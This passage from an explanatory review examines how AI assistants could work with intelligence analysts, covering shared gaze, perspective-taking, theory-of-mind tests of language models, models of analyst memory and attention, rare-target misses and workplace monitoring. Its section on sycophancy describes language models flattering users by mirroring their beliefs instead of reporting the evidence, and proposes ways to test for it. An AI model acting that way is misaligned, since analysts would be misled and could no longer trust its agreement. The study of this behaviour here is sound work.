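| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better, and they saw less need to double-check. Their ratings of trust did not differ significantly from the other group's. Answering questions made them more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations, but they still told the two apart about as well. The gap between their acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations was 24 points, compared with 22 in the other group. Some of this increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used their answers to tailor its recommendations, but the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from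 that of being asked.

People also accepted flawed recommendations more often when the error concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60% of the time, compared with 43% when it concerned another part). In each case the assistant had followed the preference they gave but broken a different requirement. The analyst could similarly miss an error if the machine asked which report she meant, correctly chose B, and then compared it with the wrong month's shipping data. Her answer would settle only the choice of report, so the machine should list its other assumptions, including the month, instead of relying on her to look for them.

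### Searching with a partner's gaze

Laboratory search tasks give the clearest measurements of what partners gain from seeing where the other is looking. In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008) had people in separate places look for a letter O among Qs. Pairs who could see each other's gaze but not talk were twice as fast as people searching alone. They were also faster than pairs who could do both, because talking took time.

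A later experiment shows how much of such a gain comes simply from having a second person. In *Searching with and against each other*, Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) asked people to find one upright striped patch among 24 tilted ones. When people searched in pairs, a red outline showed each person where their partner was looking, and the search ended when either responded. To estimate how two people would do without seeing each other's gaze, the researchers paired solo searches in which the target was in the same place and kept the faster time from each pair.

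| | Median time | Targets found per second |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5.8 s | 0.14 |
| Two people, gaze hidden (estimate) | about 3.8 s | 0.22 |
| Two people, gaze shared | 2.8 s | 0.26 |

Of the three seconds saved, about two came from adding a person and one from sharing gaze. The error rate stayed at 2%. The pairs gained by looking at different things, since each partner used the outline to avoid areas the other had covered. The pairs that overlapped least rated their cooperation highest. An analyst and an agent could likewise divide a pile of reports if each could see which ones the other had read.

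Other experiments found smaller benefits or none. Niehorster and colleagues describe one with a very similar task in which pairs were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as individuals. In two others, both partners had to find the target before the search ended. One found no gain in speed, and the other found that pairs were slower than individuals because people spent time monitoring their partners. Analysts often have to agree on what an image shows, so these two experiments may be closer to their work. *Look together* (Zhang, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2016) found that gaze markers made it easier for people at the same display to coordinate, but raised concerns about distraction and privacy.

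In *Seeing Eye to Eye*, Teng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a machine as the partner. Sixty people wore an Apple headset while they made coffee with an espresso machine, sorted ten books by their own criteria and looked for faults on a circuit board. One group's assistant followed their gaze and gestures, highlighted what it was attending to, remembered earlier exchanges and let them correct its understanding. The other group's assistant used the same AI models without these features.

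| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant with shared attention and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges containing an error | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| Exchanges per task spent on corrections | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Average time per task | 345 s | 330 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the difference in time is not, even though the paper's abstract reports a significant reduction. Sorting books took longer with the new assistant (354 seconds against 309), though this could also be chance. The assistant needed four or five seconds to respond, and some people had already chosen a shelf by the time its highlight appeared. It also misread behaviour. One participant pointed out that holding an object doesn't mean wanting to use it. Similarly, an analyst who opens a report doesn't necessarily want to use it.

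Because the assistant combined several features, the experiment can't show how much shared attention contributed. Users attributed much of the benefit to the assistant's memory of their sorting rules. Analysts rarely need their hands free, so a machine that remembered which document they called "the port report" yesterday might give them much of the same benefit without eye tracking.

### What a partner can see, and how it looks to them

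Partners who attend to the same thing can still see it differently. Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. At level 1, a person works out what someone else can see, and at level 2, how it appears to them. If a map lies on a table between two people, level 1 is enough to realise that both can see the port, but realising that the map is upside down for one of them takes level 2.

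Reports can differ in the same way. Suppose the analyst has a colleague without clearance for the satellite programme, so the colleague's copy of report B omits every mention of a satellite. Both ask the same machine what the guarded crates contained. The machine has to register that the colleague can't read the missing passages (level 1) and what the rest of the report suggests to him without them (level 2). He may think that crates leaving a port under guard are a shipment of weapons.

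A machine with access to the full report can reveal the secret to an analyst who has only a redacted copy. Replying "I can't discuss the satellite" would obviously do so, but a probability could also give something away. Suppose the analyst's copy supports a 50% chance that the crates held weapons, while the full report supports 5%. If the machine answers 5%, he can infer that hidden information almost rules weapons out. Answering 50% would protect the secret but leave him with a figure that the full evidence contradicts.

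No choice of words removes this conflict. The agency could restrict the machine to documents the analyst is allowed to read, state on the screen that the answer rests only on those, and alert somebody with both clearances to decide whether he needs to know more. The software that controls access should enforce the restriction, rather than leaving it to the language model's judgement, because a model can't accidentally leak a secret passage it never receives.

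Laird and colleagues give a simpler, physical example of level 1, in which a machine should supply extra information when it refers to an object its partner can't easily see. An assistant for analysts could similarly quote a passage when it cites a report the reader hasn't opened.

### From perspectives to beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. Perspective-taking contributes to it, because what people have seen shapes what they believe. In the best-known test, children hear that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it, and they have to say where Sally will look. According to *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (Williams, Fiore and Jentsch, 2022), psychologists traditionally hold that children understand at about age four that Sally will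 look in the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there.

A harder version adds Grace, who watches everything. Children must work out that Grace knows that Sally has a false belief. The port case has the same structure. The colleague wrongly believes that the crates held weapons, and the analyst knows that he believes it. A machine helping her write to him would have to account for his false belief, her knowledge of it, and the rule that she can't tell him why he is wrong.

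Williams and colleagues argue that machines need an artificial theory of mind to work well with people, partly so that they can find and correct false or incomplete beliefs. They also expect it to help a machine decide how to explain itself to experts and novices. They make the case for building such systems but do not test one. A machine might also achieve a good deal with a much simpler record of who has read what. If an analyst hasn't opened a correction to a report, the machine can point it out without any theory of what the analyst wants.

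### Working out which report she means

The Rational Speech Act model, developed by the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, describes mathematically how speakers and listeners reason about each other. A speaker chooses words by considering how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by considering why the speaker chose them.

Suppose an analyst can request a report only by saying "port report" or "satellite report". Report A is about a port, and report B is about a port and a satellite. The analyst is equally likely to want either report, and says "port report".

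1. A literal listener considers only which reports fit the words. "Port report" fits both, so each has a 50% chance. "Satellite report" fits only B, so B has a 100% chance.
2. The speaker favours phrases that would lead a literal listener to the right report. If she means A, only "port report" is true, so she uses it every time. If she means B, "port report" would succeed with a chance of 0.5 and "satellite report" with a chance of 1. She chooses between them in that proportion, so she says "port report" 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, of the time.
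3. A listener who models the speaker works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(A, given "port report") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The listener now gives A a 75% chance, up from 50%, because an analyst who meant B would probably have mentioned the satellite. The chance of A would still rise to 67% if the analyst weren't trying to be helpful and picked at random among the true phrases, because she would then say "port report" only half the time when she meant B.

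The answer depends on what the machine assumes about her. The same calculation gives different results in other situations.

| Situation | Chance of A after "port report" |
|---|---|
| Both reports equally likely, and she knows about the satellite | 75% |
| She has worked on B all morning, so B starts out four times as likely | 43% |
| Both equally likely, but her copy of B omits the satellite | 50% |
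| Both equally likely, with an even chance that her copy omits it | 60% |

In the second row, joint attention has changed the starting odds. In the third, the speaker is in the colleague's position and doesn't know that B involves a satellite. He would say "port report" whichever report he meant, so the machine can't infer anything from his not mentioning the satellite. A machine that applied the 75% figure to him would be ignoring his perspective.

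At 75%, the machine would still choose the wrong report one time in four, so it should ask unless a mistake would be trivial. Laird and colleagues noted in 2019 that experiments on this kind of language understanding had mostly used very simple laboratory tasks. A real archive holds thousands of reports, and an analyst can describe each in many ways. Language models handle this variety much better than the formal model does, but they don't show the assumptions about the speaker behind their choices, so an analyst can't correct a mistaken assumption.

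### Whether language models have a theory of mind

By 2024, language models did well on many of the standard stories used to test theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when somebody had unintentionally said something tactless. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to an answer.

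Critics reply that a model may have learned what such stories look like. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered details in ways that should change the answer. In one story, a person looks at a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the usual version she cannot see inside, so she believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. That model is long out of date and newer ones may pass, but the criticism also applies to any later test whose stories resemble published ones.

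Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over whether these models have theory of mind to a disagreement about what the tests should measure. Some researchers want to know whether a model behaves as people do, and others whether it reaches its answers by the same kind of computation. An intelligence agency cares mainly about behaviour, but the computation matters too, because a model that relied on familiar story patterns could pass every published test and still fail when analysts held an unusual combination of clearances.

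Most of these tests also treat the model as a spectator. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) instead had people and OpenAI's o1-preview try to persuade another character to change a decision, which required finding out what the character knew and wanted. People scored 11% higher than the model, but the model did better than people when players received the character's knowledge and preferences at the start. Moore and colleagues suggest that people did better without this information because they knew to ask for it. The study tested only one model, and much stronger ones have since appeared, but the difference matters for a teammate. A machine might reason well about an analyst's knowledge when given a list of what he has read, but fail to ask him when it has no list.

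### Whether people who take perspectives do better with AI

The analyst's own perspective-taking may matter as much as the machine's. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to another's perspective did better than others when working with the AI, but not when working alone. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking.

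A likely reason is that such people give the machine information it lacks. An analyst who realises that it has no access to Tuesday's cable will paste in the relevant paragraph, or at least discount an answer produced without it. The study does not establish this cause, and its participants were not analysts. Effort might instead explain the result, since people who try harder may write fuller messages that both show more perspective-taking and get better answers. An experiment could test the idea by training some analysts to ask themselves "What can it not see?" before each request and comparing their results with those of analysts who spent the same time on other training.

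### When the machine knows what the analyst believes

A machine that has worked out what the analyst believes can use this to correct her or to please her. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If she writes that the crates probably held weapons, a helpful machine would recognise that she has missed the passage about the satellite, while a sycophantic one would look for further signs of weapons.

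Training can encourage the second response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers use such preferences to train their models. A user's question can also invite agreement without stating an opinion. For example, "Who ordered the weapons onto the ship?" presupposes that there were weapons. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* distinguishes models that reject such a false assumption from those that accommodate it. If a model answers with an officer's name, it adds the weapons to the common ground before anybody has checked that they existed.

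Giving a model more information about a user can make it more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this background, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also echoed a user's point of view more, but only when they could infer it accurately. Better perspective-taking therefore came with more mirroring in that experiment, and long-term profiles of analysts would carry the same risk.

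To see what the analyst loses when the machine defers to her, suppose her hypothesis has an even chance of being right, and the machine's own judgement is right 80% of the time whether or not her hypothesis is right. Suppose also that when its judgement differs from hers, the machine sometimes gives her answer instead of its own.

| How often it abandons its judgement | Chance she is right if it agrees | Chance she is right if it disagrees |
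|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% |
| Half the time | 60% | 20% |
| Always | 50% | – |

In the second row, the machine agrees with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and 60% of those where she is wrong, so its agreement raises her chance of being right only to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. Its disagreement is rarer than before but just as informative. An analyst who suspects sycophancy should therefore give less weight to the machine's agreement but still take its disagreement seriously. In practice people may do the opposite, since disagreement is less welcome.

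If the analyst withheld her hypothesis until the machine had stored its own assessment, a safeguard the medical trial with GPT-4 pointed to, the machine's agreement with her would regain its value. But a machine without access to her hypothesis could not identify which passage would surprise her. A second copy of the model could therefore receive both the stored assessment and her hypothesis, and decide what to show her first, without being able to change the assessment.

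An agency could test a machine for sycophancy by giving it the same reports twice, once saying that the analyst thinks the crates held weapons and once saying that she thinks they held satellite parts. If the verdict changes to match her belief, the machine is sycophantic. The agency should also compare the reports the machine retrieves each time, because it could give the same verdict twice and still favour her belief by listing first the reports that support it.

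Telling the machine to argue against the analyst would not fix the problem. If it objects to everything, its objections do not depend on whether she is wrong, so its disagreement is as uninformative as automatic agreement. It may still find a report she overlooked, but she would have to judge the report itself and give no weight to the machine's disagreement.

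## Models of how analysts behave

A machine that points out a report the analyst has not opened is using a very simple model of her, a list of what she has read. A fuller model might predict which important reports she will dismiss, what she will forget within days, or which lead she will follow next. These predictions require data about her, some of which she may not want her employer to have.

### How much of a person to model

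Laird and colleagues left open how much about a person a machine needs to model. At one extreme, the only model is the designer's own assumptions about users. A designer whose software lists the newest reports first, for example, assumes that users care most about recent information. A machine could instead hold an explicit model of the analyst's goals, or of the limits of her attention and memory, and show her less information when she is close to those limits.

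One way to choose what to predict is to ask whether the prediction would change what the machine does. Suppose an analyst reads hundreds of reports a day for signs that a country is about to test a missile. If the machine predicts that she will overlook a report of liquid oxygen being delivered to a launch site, it can show her the report again. Predicting her next mouse click would not change what it does.

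The machine would also benefit from predicting when the analyst acts out of habit. She may check one launch site every morning because the evidence points there, or because she always has. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases until the country moves its tests elsewhere. Mathematical models of goal-directed and habitual choice exist, but Laird and colleagues note that researchers have tested them mainly on small laboratory problems.

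Four kinds of model could supply predictions about an analyst.

| Kind of model | What it predicts | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of sensemaking | What kind of work she is doing and what help would suit it | Interviews with analysts and observation of their work | It fits almost any order of work, so it rarely predicts her next step |
| Expertise described in interviews | Which cues an expert notices and what she learns from the work | Detailed accounts of past cases | It depends on memory and on a few cases |
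| Cognitive architecture | What she will remember and how long a step will take | A precise description of the task and of her knowledge | Researchers have to add new parts for each new task |
| Learned from behaviour | Her next choice | Large numbers of recorded choices | It is unreliable in unfamiliar situations and reproduces her mistakes |

### Stages of sensemaking and accounts of expertise

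Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published the best-known stage model of analysts' work in 2005. In it, the missile analyst first collects in a "shoebox" the reports that might matter. She extracts the useful parts into an evidence file, arranges them in a structure such as a timeline, forms a hypothesis that a test is due within a week, and writes it up. Pirolli and Card group these steps into a foraging loop, in which she searches and filters, and a sensemaking loop, in which she organises evidence and fits it to hypotheses. She can also work backwards. For example, once she suspects a test, she might look for warnings to ships near the expected splashdown.

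A machine could use the model to decide what help to offer. While the analyst is filling the shoebox, she may want more reports. Once she is building the timeline, she would probably prefer to learn that it has no entries for the past four days. But the model allows her to move in either direction at any point, so almost any sequence of actions is consistent with it. This makes the model hard to disprove by experiment, and it cannot predict which of two reports she will open next.

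*Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) collects many diagrams of analysts' work, nearly all of which describe sensemaking, workflow or decision-making. Some came from studies of working analysts and others were syntheses of earlier ideas, so a designer should check what evidence supports a diagram before building software around it.

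Interviews about particular cases give more detail on what an expert notices. Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed six defence intelligence analysts, who each described a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts specialised in subjects such as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups, but their accounts followed a similar path. A request, a gap in knowledge or an odd event starts the work. The analyst recognises what kind of problem it is and what the customer already knows. She uses intuition to fill gaps with a provisional story, then tests that story through lines of inquiry. Colleagues challenge the resulting insights before she makes a claim.

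The similarity may partly reflect the method. A single researcher coded the interviews, starting from a path that earlier work had proposed for criminal intelligence, although the analysts checked the diagrams of their own cases. Memorable tasks may also involve more intuition and insight than routine ones.

The most useful prediction from these interviews is that automation may, over time, make analysts worse at noticing unusual events. If software extracts names and places from incoming reports and puts them in a database, the analyst no longer has to read the reports. This saves her hours, so a short trial would look successful. But Hepenstal and colleagues found that routine reading teaches analysts what is normal, which they need to know to notice what is unusual. After a year without it, the missile analyst might see a fuel delivery in the database and not realise that fuel never arrives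 at that site in winter. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest displays that let analysts keep building this background knowledge, though they did not test any.

### Cognitive architectures

Workshop participants favoured cognitive architectures, which are programs based on theories of how the mind works. They simulate memory, attention and the choice of actions. To model a task, researchers add the facts and rules a person would use, then run the program and compare its answers, errors and timing with people's. Laird and colleagues discuss ACT-R and Soar, which researchers have used both to model people and to control robots. The same architecture could therefore run a machine's own reasoning and its model of a teammate.

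ACT-R's account of memory shows how specific the predictions can be. Each fact has an activation, *B*, which rises whenever a person uses the fact and then decays:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use. The chance of recalling the fact when it is needed is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s))

The threshold τ is the activation required for recall, and *s* is the amount of random variation. Suppose time is measured in days, τ is 0 and *s* is 0.4. If the analyst read about a fuel delivery once, four days ago, *B* is ln(0.5), or −0.69, and she has a 15% chance of recalling it. If she read about a new radar three times, one, four and nine days ago, *B* is 0.61 and the chance is 82%. A machine with this model would remind her of the fuel delivery but not the radar.

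The values of τ and *s* in this example are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them for each person. It would also have to guess what counts as a use, since she may have thought about the fuel delivery on the way home. The knowledge a full model requires is a bigger difficulty. Oh and Gobet (2026) point out in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that such models typically need new components for each new kind of experiment. Writing down everything a missile analyst knows would take far longer than describing a laboratory task. The memory equations are more practical because they can work from a record of what she has read.

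### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can train a language model to predict what people do instead of writing the rules themselves. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model trained on 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The researchers turned each experiment into text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and trained the Llama language model to predict the next choice. The trained model could also predict behaviour in experiments it was not trained on.

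Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data to see how far such predictions extend. They measured error as the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability a model assigned to the choice the person made. The table also shows the error converted back into a typical probability.

| | New people in familiar experiments | 18 unfamiliar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error of eight comparable models | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.79 to 1.03 |
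| Typical probability given to the real choice | 58% to 60% | 36% to 45% |
| Trained models that beat the best model without this training | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The two sets of experiments may differ in difficulty, so the drop in probability is hard to interpret. The last row is more informative. On unfamiliar experiments, 11 of the models trained on millions of human choices did worse than a large language model without that training. Larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments, but size made almost no difference on familiar ones. An agency that tested a small model only on familiar tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how well the model would predict analysts' behaviour in a crisis.

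Critics have suggested that these models only continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with placeholders. The models lost 76% of what they had learned from training, so they were using the task itself. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's creators present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Oh and Gobet reply that models of this kind do not explain how people make a choice, but estimate how predictable behaviour is, and so how much room a proper theory has to improve. Researchers can also combine the approaches. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies the method to programmers reading code, describes earlier work that refined a readable model of a task until it predicted nearly as well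 as Centaur.

An agency could instead train a model on its own logs of what each analyst searched for, opened, saved and dismissed. The data would come from the right job, but they would record what analysts did, not what they should have done. If an analyst always ignores reports from one source, a model that predicts this is accurate whether or not the source is any good. A machine teammate also needs a standard for judging the analyst's choices.

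### Why people miss rare targets

Signal detection theory provides both a prediction of what a person will do and a standard of what would be best. Suppose each report gives the missile analyst an impression of how strongly it points to a test. Relevant reports give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength at which she decides to flag a report. If *p* is the share of reports that are relevant, and irrelevant ones average 0, the best criterion is:

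x = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If d′ is 2, misses and false alarms are equally serious, and half the reports are relevant, then *x* is 1. She flags 84% of the relevant reports and 16% of the others. If only 1% are relevant, *x* rises to 3.3 and she flags only about 10% of the relevant reports, although she can tell the two kinds apart as well as before. The next table gives the results for 10,000 reports, of which 100 are relevant.

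| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion | Relevant reports found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 times as high | 1.8 | 58 | 356 |
| 99 times as high | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, missing 90 relevant reports is the right policy. It produces 95 errors, compared with 1,587 if she kept the criterion that suited the half-and-half pile and 100 if she never flagged anything. She misses so many because the policy treats a missed missile test as no worse than a wasted phone call. People make this trade without noticing, so an analyst who would say that a miss is a hundred times worse may still be weighting the two errors equally, as in the first row.

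Real searchers also become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, though less than the equal-cost calculation recommends. In the original laboratory experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of items contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The clinic and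 the laboratory differed in other ways too, and the false-alarm rates, 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, were close enough for the difference to be chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a more cautious criterion may not explain all of the misses.

However, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that rare targets made people's criterion 1.8 standard deviations more cautious (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1) but did not reliably change their sensitivity. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

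Caruso and colleagues also found a much larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Analysts seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overestimate how cautious they become. Analysts might even make the opposite error, since in some experiments people who sorted items into categories without feedback widened a category as its members became rare. For example, an analyst who has seen no launch preparations for a year might start to count ordinary maintenance as preparation. A machine that assumed she was always too cautious would then make her judgments less accurate.

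### Using the prediction

The most direct remedy is to raise the proportion of relevant reports in the pile the analyst reads. Suppose a machine filters the 10,000 reports and passes on 90 of the 100 relevant ones along with 360 others. Relevant reports now make up 20% of her pile. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, her best criterion drops to 1.7 and she flags 62% of the relevant ones, or 56 reports, compared with 10 when she read everything. This assumes that she and the machine rely on different clues. If the machine passes on the same irrelevant reports that would have fooled her, the gain will be smaller.

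Telling or forcing people to search harder has often failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsuccessful methods, including delaying the response and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not looked at. One successful method asked people to pick the item most like a target on every display, but this amounts to a false alarm whenever the display contains no target.

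Becker and colleagues instead mixed in extra items that contained known targets, and told people afterwards where the targets were. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the real items contained a T. The students found more of the real targets when the extra items were present, without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra items worked by making targets seem more common and directing people's eyes towards similar shapes. They helped less when the real target looked different from the ones in the extra items. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

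The evidence for this remedy is mixed in other settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of an earlier set of seven remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

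In intelligence work, a false report can also spread. An analyst who finds an invented account of a missile on its launcher may phone a colleague before the software reveals that it was a test. An agency would do better to run short practice sessions on old, clearly labelled reports. These would have to cover many kinds of launch preparation, since practice might help analysts little with a test that resembled none of the examples.

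A machine could also prompt an analyst to look again at items she missed. The National Academies committee describes three ways in which experts miss things: they never look at the relevant item, look but do not register it as important, or consider it and decide wrongly. A log of what the analyst opened, and for how long, can partly distinguish these cases. For example, she may have left a report on liquid oxygen unopened, opened it for four seconds, or opened it for three minutes and then dismissed it. In the first two cases, the machine can show her the report again. In the third, she needs a new reason to reconsider it, such as a second report from the same site.

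The committee also asked whether a machine should send an analyst more reports if she marks them all as uninteresting. The theory suggests caution, because adding irrelevant reports would make relevant ones even rarer. She may be dismissing reports because they are irrelevant or because she has stopped expecting to find anything of interest. To find out which, the machine could have another analyst read a small sample of the reports she dismissed.

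### A daily report for one analyst

One practical use of an analyst model is to decide what one person should read each morning. The main goal of the Summer Conference on Applied Data Science was to build such a "tailored daily report". The conference first met for eight weeks in 2022 at North Carolina State University, where Block and colleagues interviewed analysts to find out how information reaches them. The analysts had between six months and 26 years of experience.

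Analysts reported that some tasks came through e-mails and formal requests, while others came from people who walked up with a "hair on fire" emergency that changed the day's plans. They also had more material than anyone could read. Finished reports often "die" in a database because the people who need them get no notification or miss it, so news travels through personal networks. Many analysts insisted that they worked alone, but they call colleagues who they know will be interested, talk over cubicle walls, and take each other through difficult sections of a report.

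These findings are preliminary, because Block and colleagues had finished only a first round of coding and included points that came up in only one interview. But the findings show a weakness in any model built from computer logs. If a colleague tells the missile analyst by phone about a fuel delivery, the log will show that she never opened the report, and the machine will present the delivery to her as news.

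A tailored report should therefore rank items by the chance that each is both relevant and new to her. The following figures are invented, and relevance and novelty are treated as independent.

| Item | Chance it is relevant | Chance she already knows | Chance it is relevant news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel delivery, reported by the next desk | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Airspace closure, on a public website | 60% | 50% | 30% |
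| Liquid oxygen purchase, reported by another agency | 40% | 10% | 36% |

A system that ranked by relevance alone would put the fuel delivery first, although it is the item the analyst needs least. The machine can use her personal network to infer what she has probably heard already, from whom, and where she lacks contacts. A new analyst knows few people to call, so she would probably gain most from the report. The best entry for her might be the name of a colleague who can explain the oxygen purchase, which would add to the informal conversations instead of replacing them.

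Differences between analysts make tailoring both worthwhile and hard. People at the conference liked to say, "If you speak to one analyst, you have spoken to one analyst", but Hepenstal and colleagues' interviewees followed similar steps. Both can be true if analysts share a general way of working but differ in what they read, whom they ask and what they find surprising. A designer could then use one set of stages for everybody and learn these differences from each person.

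### Narrowing what she sees

A report that adapts to what an analyst opens can amplify a mild preference until other topics almost disappear. Suppose the report starts with half its items on a country's missiles and half on its economy, and each day she opens 60% of the missile items and 40% of the economic ones. If the system divides each day's report in proportion to what she opened the day before, the ratio of missile to economic items grows by half every day. Missiles take up 88% of the report after five adjustments and 98% after ten. She may then miss economic news that affects the missile programme, such as the country running out of money for tests.

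This process is especially likely to make analysts miss rare events. A source that is nearly always irrelevant gets few clicks, so the system shows it less. When the source finally produces something important, the analyst either does not receive it or has stopped expecting anything from it. The analyst's caution and the system's adaptation then reinforce each other.

A fixed share of the report, perhaps a fifth, could come from outside the model's recommendations. Some of these items could be random, which would also show whether the analyst's interests had changed. Others could be reports that fit none of the current explanations. The National Academies committee wanted its imagined system to flag such reports so that the analyst could decide whether they were irrelevant or called for a new explanation. She will find most of the random and flagged items useless, so an agency that judged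 the system by how many recommendations she opened would soon remove them.

### When the model fits somebody else

A model of the average analyst may not describe any actual analyst. If analysts miss 30% of rare targets on average, each might miss 30%, or half might miss 10% and the other half 50%. In the second case, a machine that arranged the same number of second looks for everyone would waste the time of those who miss 10% and give too few to those who miss 50%.

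The usual solution is to start from the group average and adjust it as evidence about the individual accumulates. For example, a system could give the group's 30% miss rate the weight of 20 observations. If an analyst then misses three of the first five known targets, her estimated miss rate becomes (20 × 0.30 + 3) / 25, or 36%. But if 1% of reports are relevant, she has to read about 500 to encounter five targets, and someone has to establish which reports those were. Personal models are therefore slowest to develop for rare events, where they would be most useful. Laird and colleagues cite tutoring software as a success for personal models, but a student answers many questions, and the software already has the correct answers.

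Practice sessions with known targets would supply the missing data faster. They would also give the agency a score for each analyst, which would help a machine time its offers of a second look. Managers could also use the score to decide whom to promote.

### Monitoring the analyst

The National Academies committee observes that intelligence staff already accept more monitoring than most workers, but it warns that systems which learn from analysts' behaviour could expose sensitive information, enable discrimination and lower morale. Monitoring can also distort the behaviour it records. People who spoke to Block and colleagues said that the amount of work credited to an analyst already affects promotion and may make colleagues more competitive.

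Sensors that read stress from the body are more intrusive. By 2019 researchers were developing versions that worked at a distance on people who were moving. Consent is harder to guarantee with these than with a wristband, because an analyst may not notice them and can't take them off. The committee added that people who rely on such devices may become worse at judging their own fatigue. It also questioned whether AI agents should have access to the readings.

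The harm from a wrong reading depends on what the agency does with it. Suppose an analyst is overloaded for 5% of her working hours, and a sensor detects 80% of those hours but also flags 10% of the others. Because overloaded hours are rare, only about 30% of the sensor's warnings are right. If a warning only postpones a routine message for ten minutes, the wrong ones do little harm. If warnings go into her personnel file, she could lose an assignment because the sensor mistook the effects of coffee for overload. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the readings on the analyst's own machine, deleting them at the end of the day and barring managers from using them.

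Analysts should also be able to see and correct what the model contains. If the system lists the missile analyst as uninterested in the economy, she can change the entry herself, which is quicker and less intrusive than having the machine infer her interests from months of clicks. She will be less able to correct a claim that she overlooks rare reports, because people are poor judges of what they have missed. The system would have to show her the reports in question so that she could check the claim.

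## Experiments on analysts working with machines

A machine that predicts what an analyst will overlook might improve her reports, or it might only make her feel supported. Researchers can test this by giving different versions of the machine to similar people and comparing their work. They have seldom managed to do so with intelligence analysts, who are busy, few in number and mostly forbidden to discuss their cases.

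### What to vary and what to record

Suppose an agency wants to know how a machine should help analysts decide whether a foreign shipyard is building a submarine. Based on the 2019 agendas, it could vary the machine's ability, its explanations, when it gives them and whether it models the analyst. It would need to test the effect of each while keeping everything else the same.

| What varies | A fair comparison | What could mislead |
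|---|---|---|
| Ability | The same screen and writing style, with answers that are right 70% or 90% of the time | A better model may also write clearer explanations |
| Explanation | A real explanation against text of the same length that gives no reasons | People may accept an answer more readily when any text comes with it |
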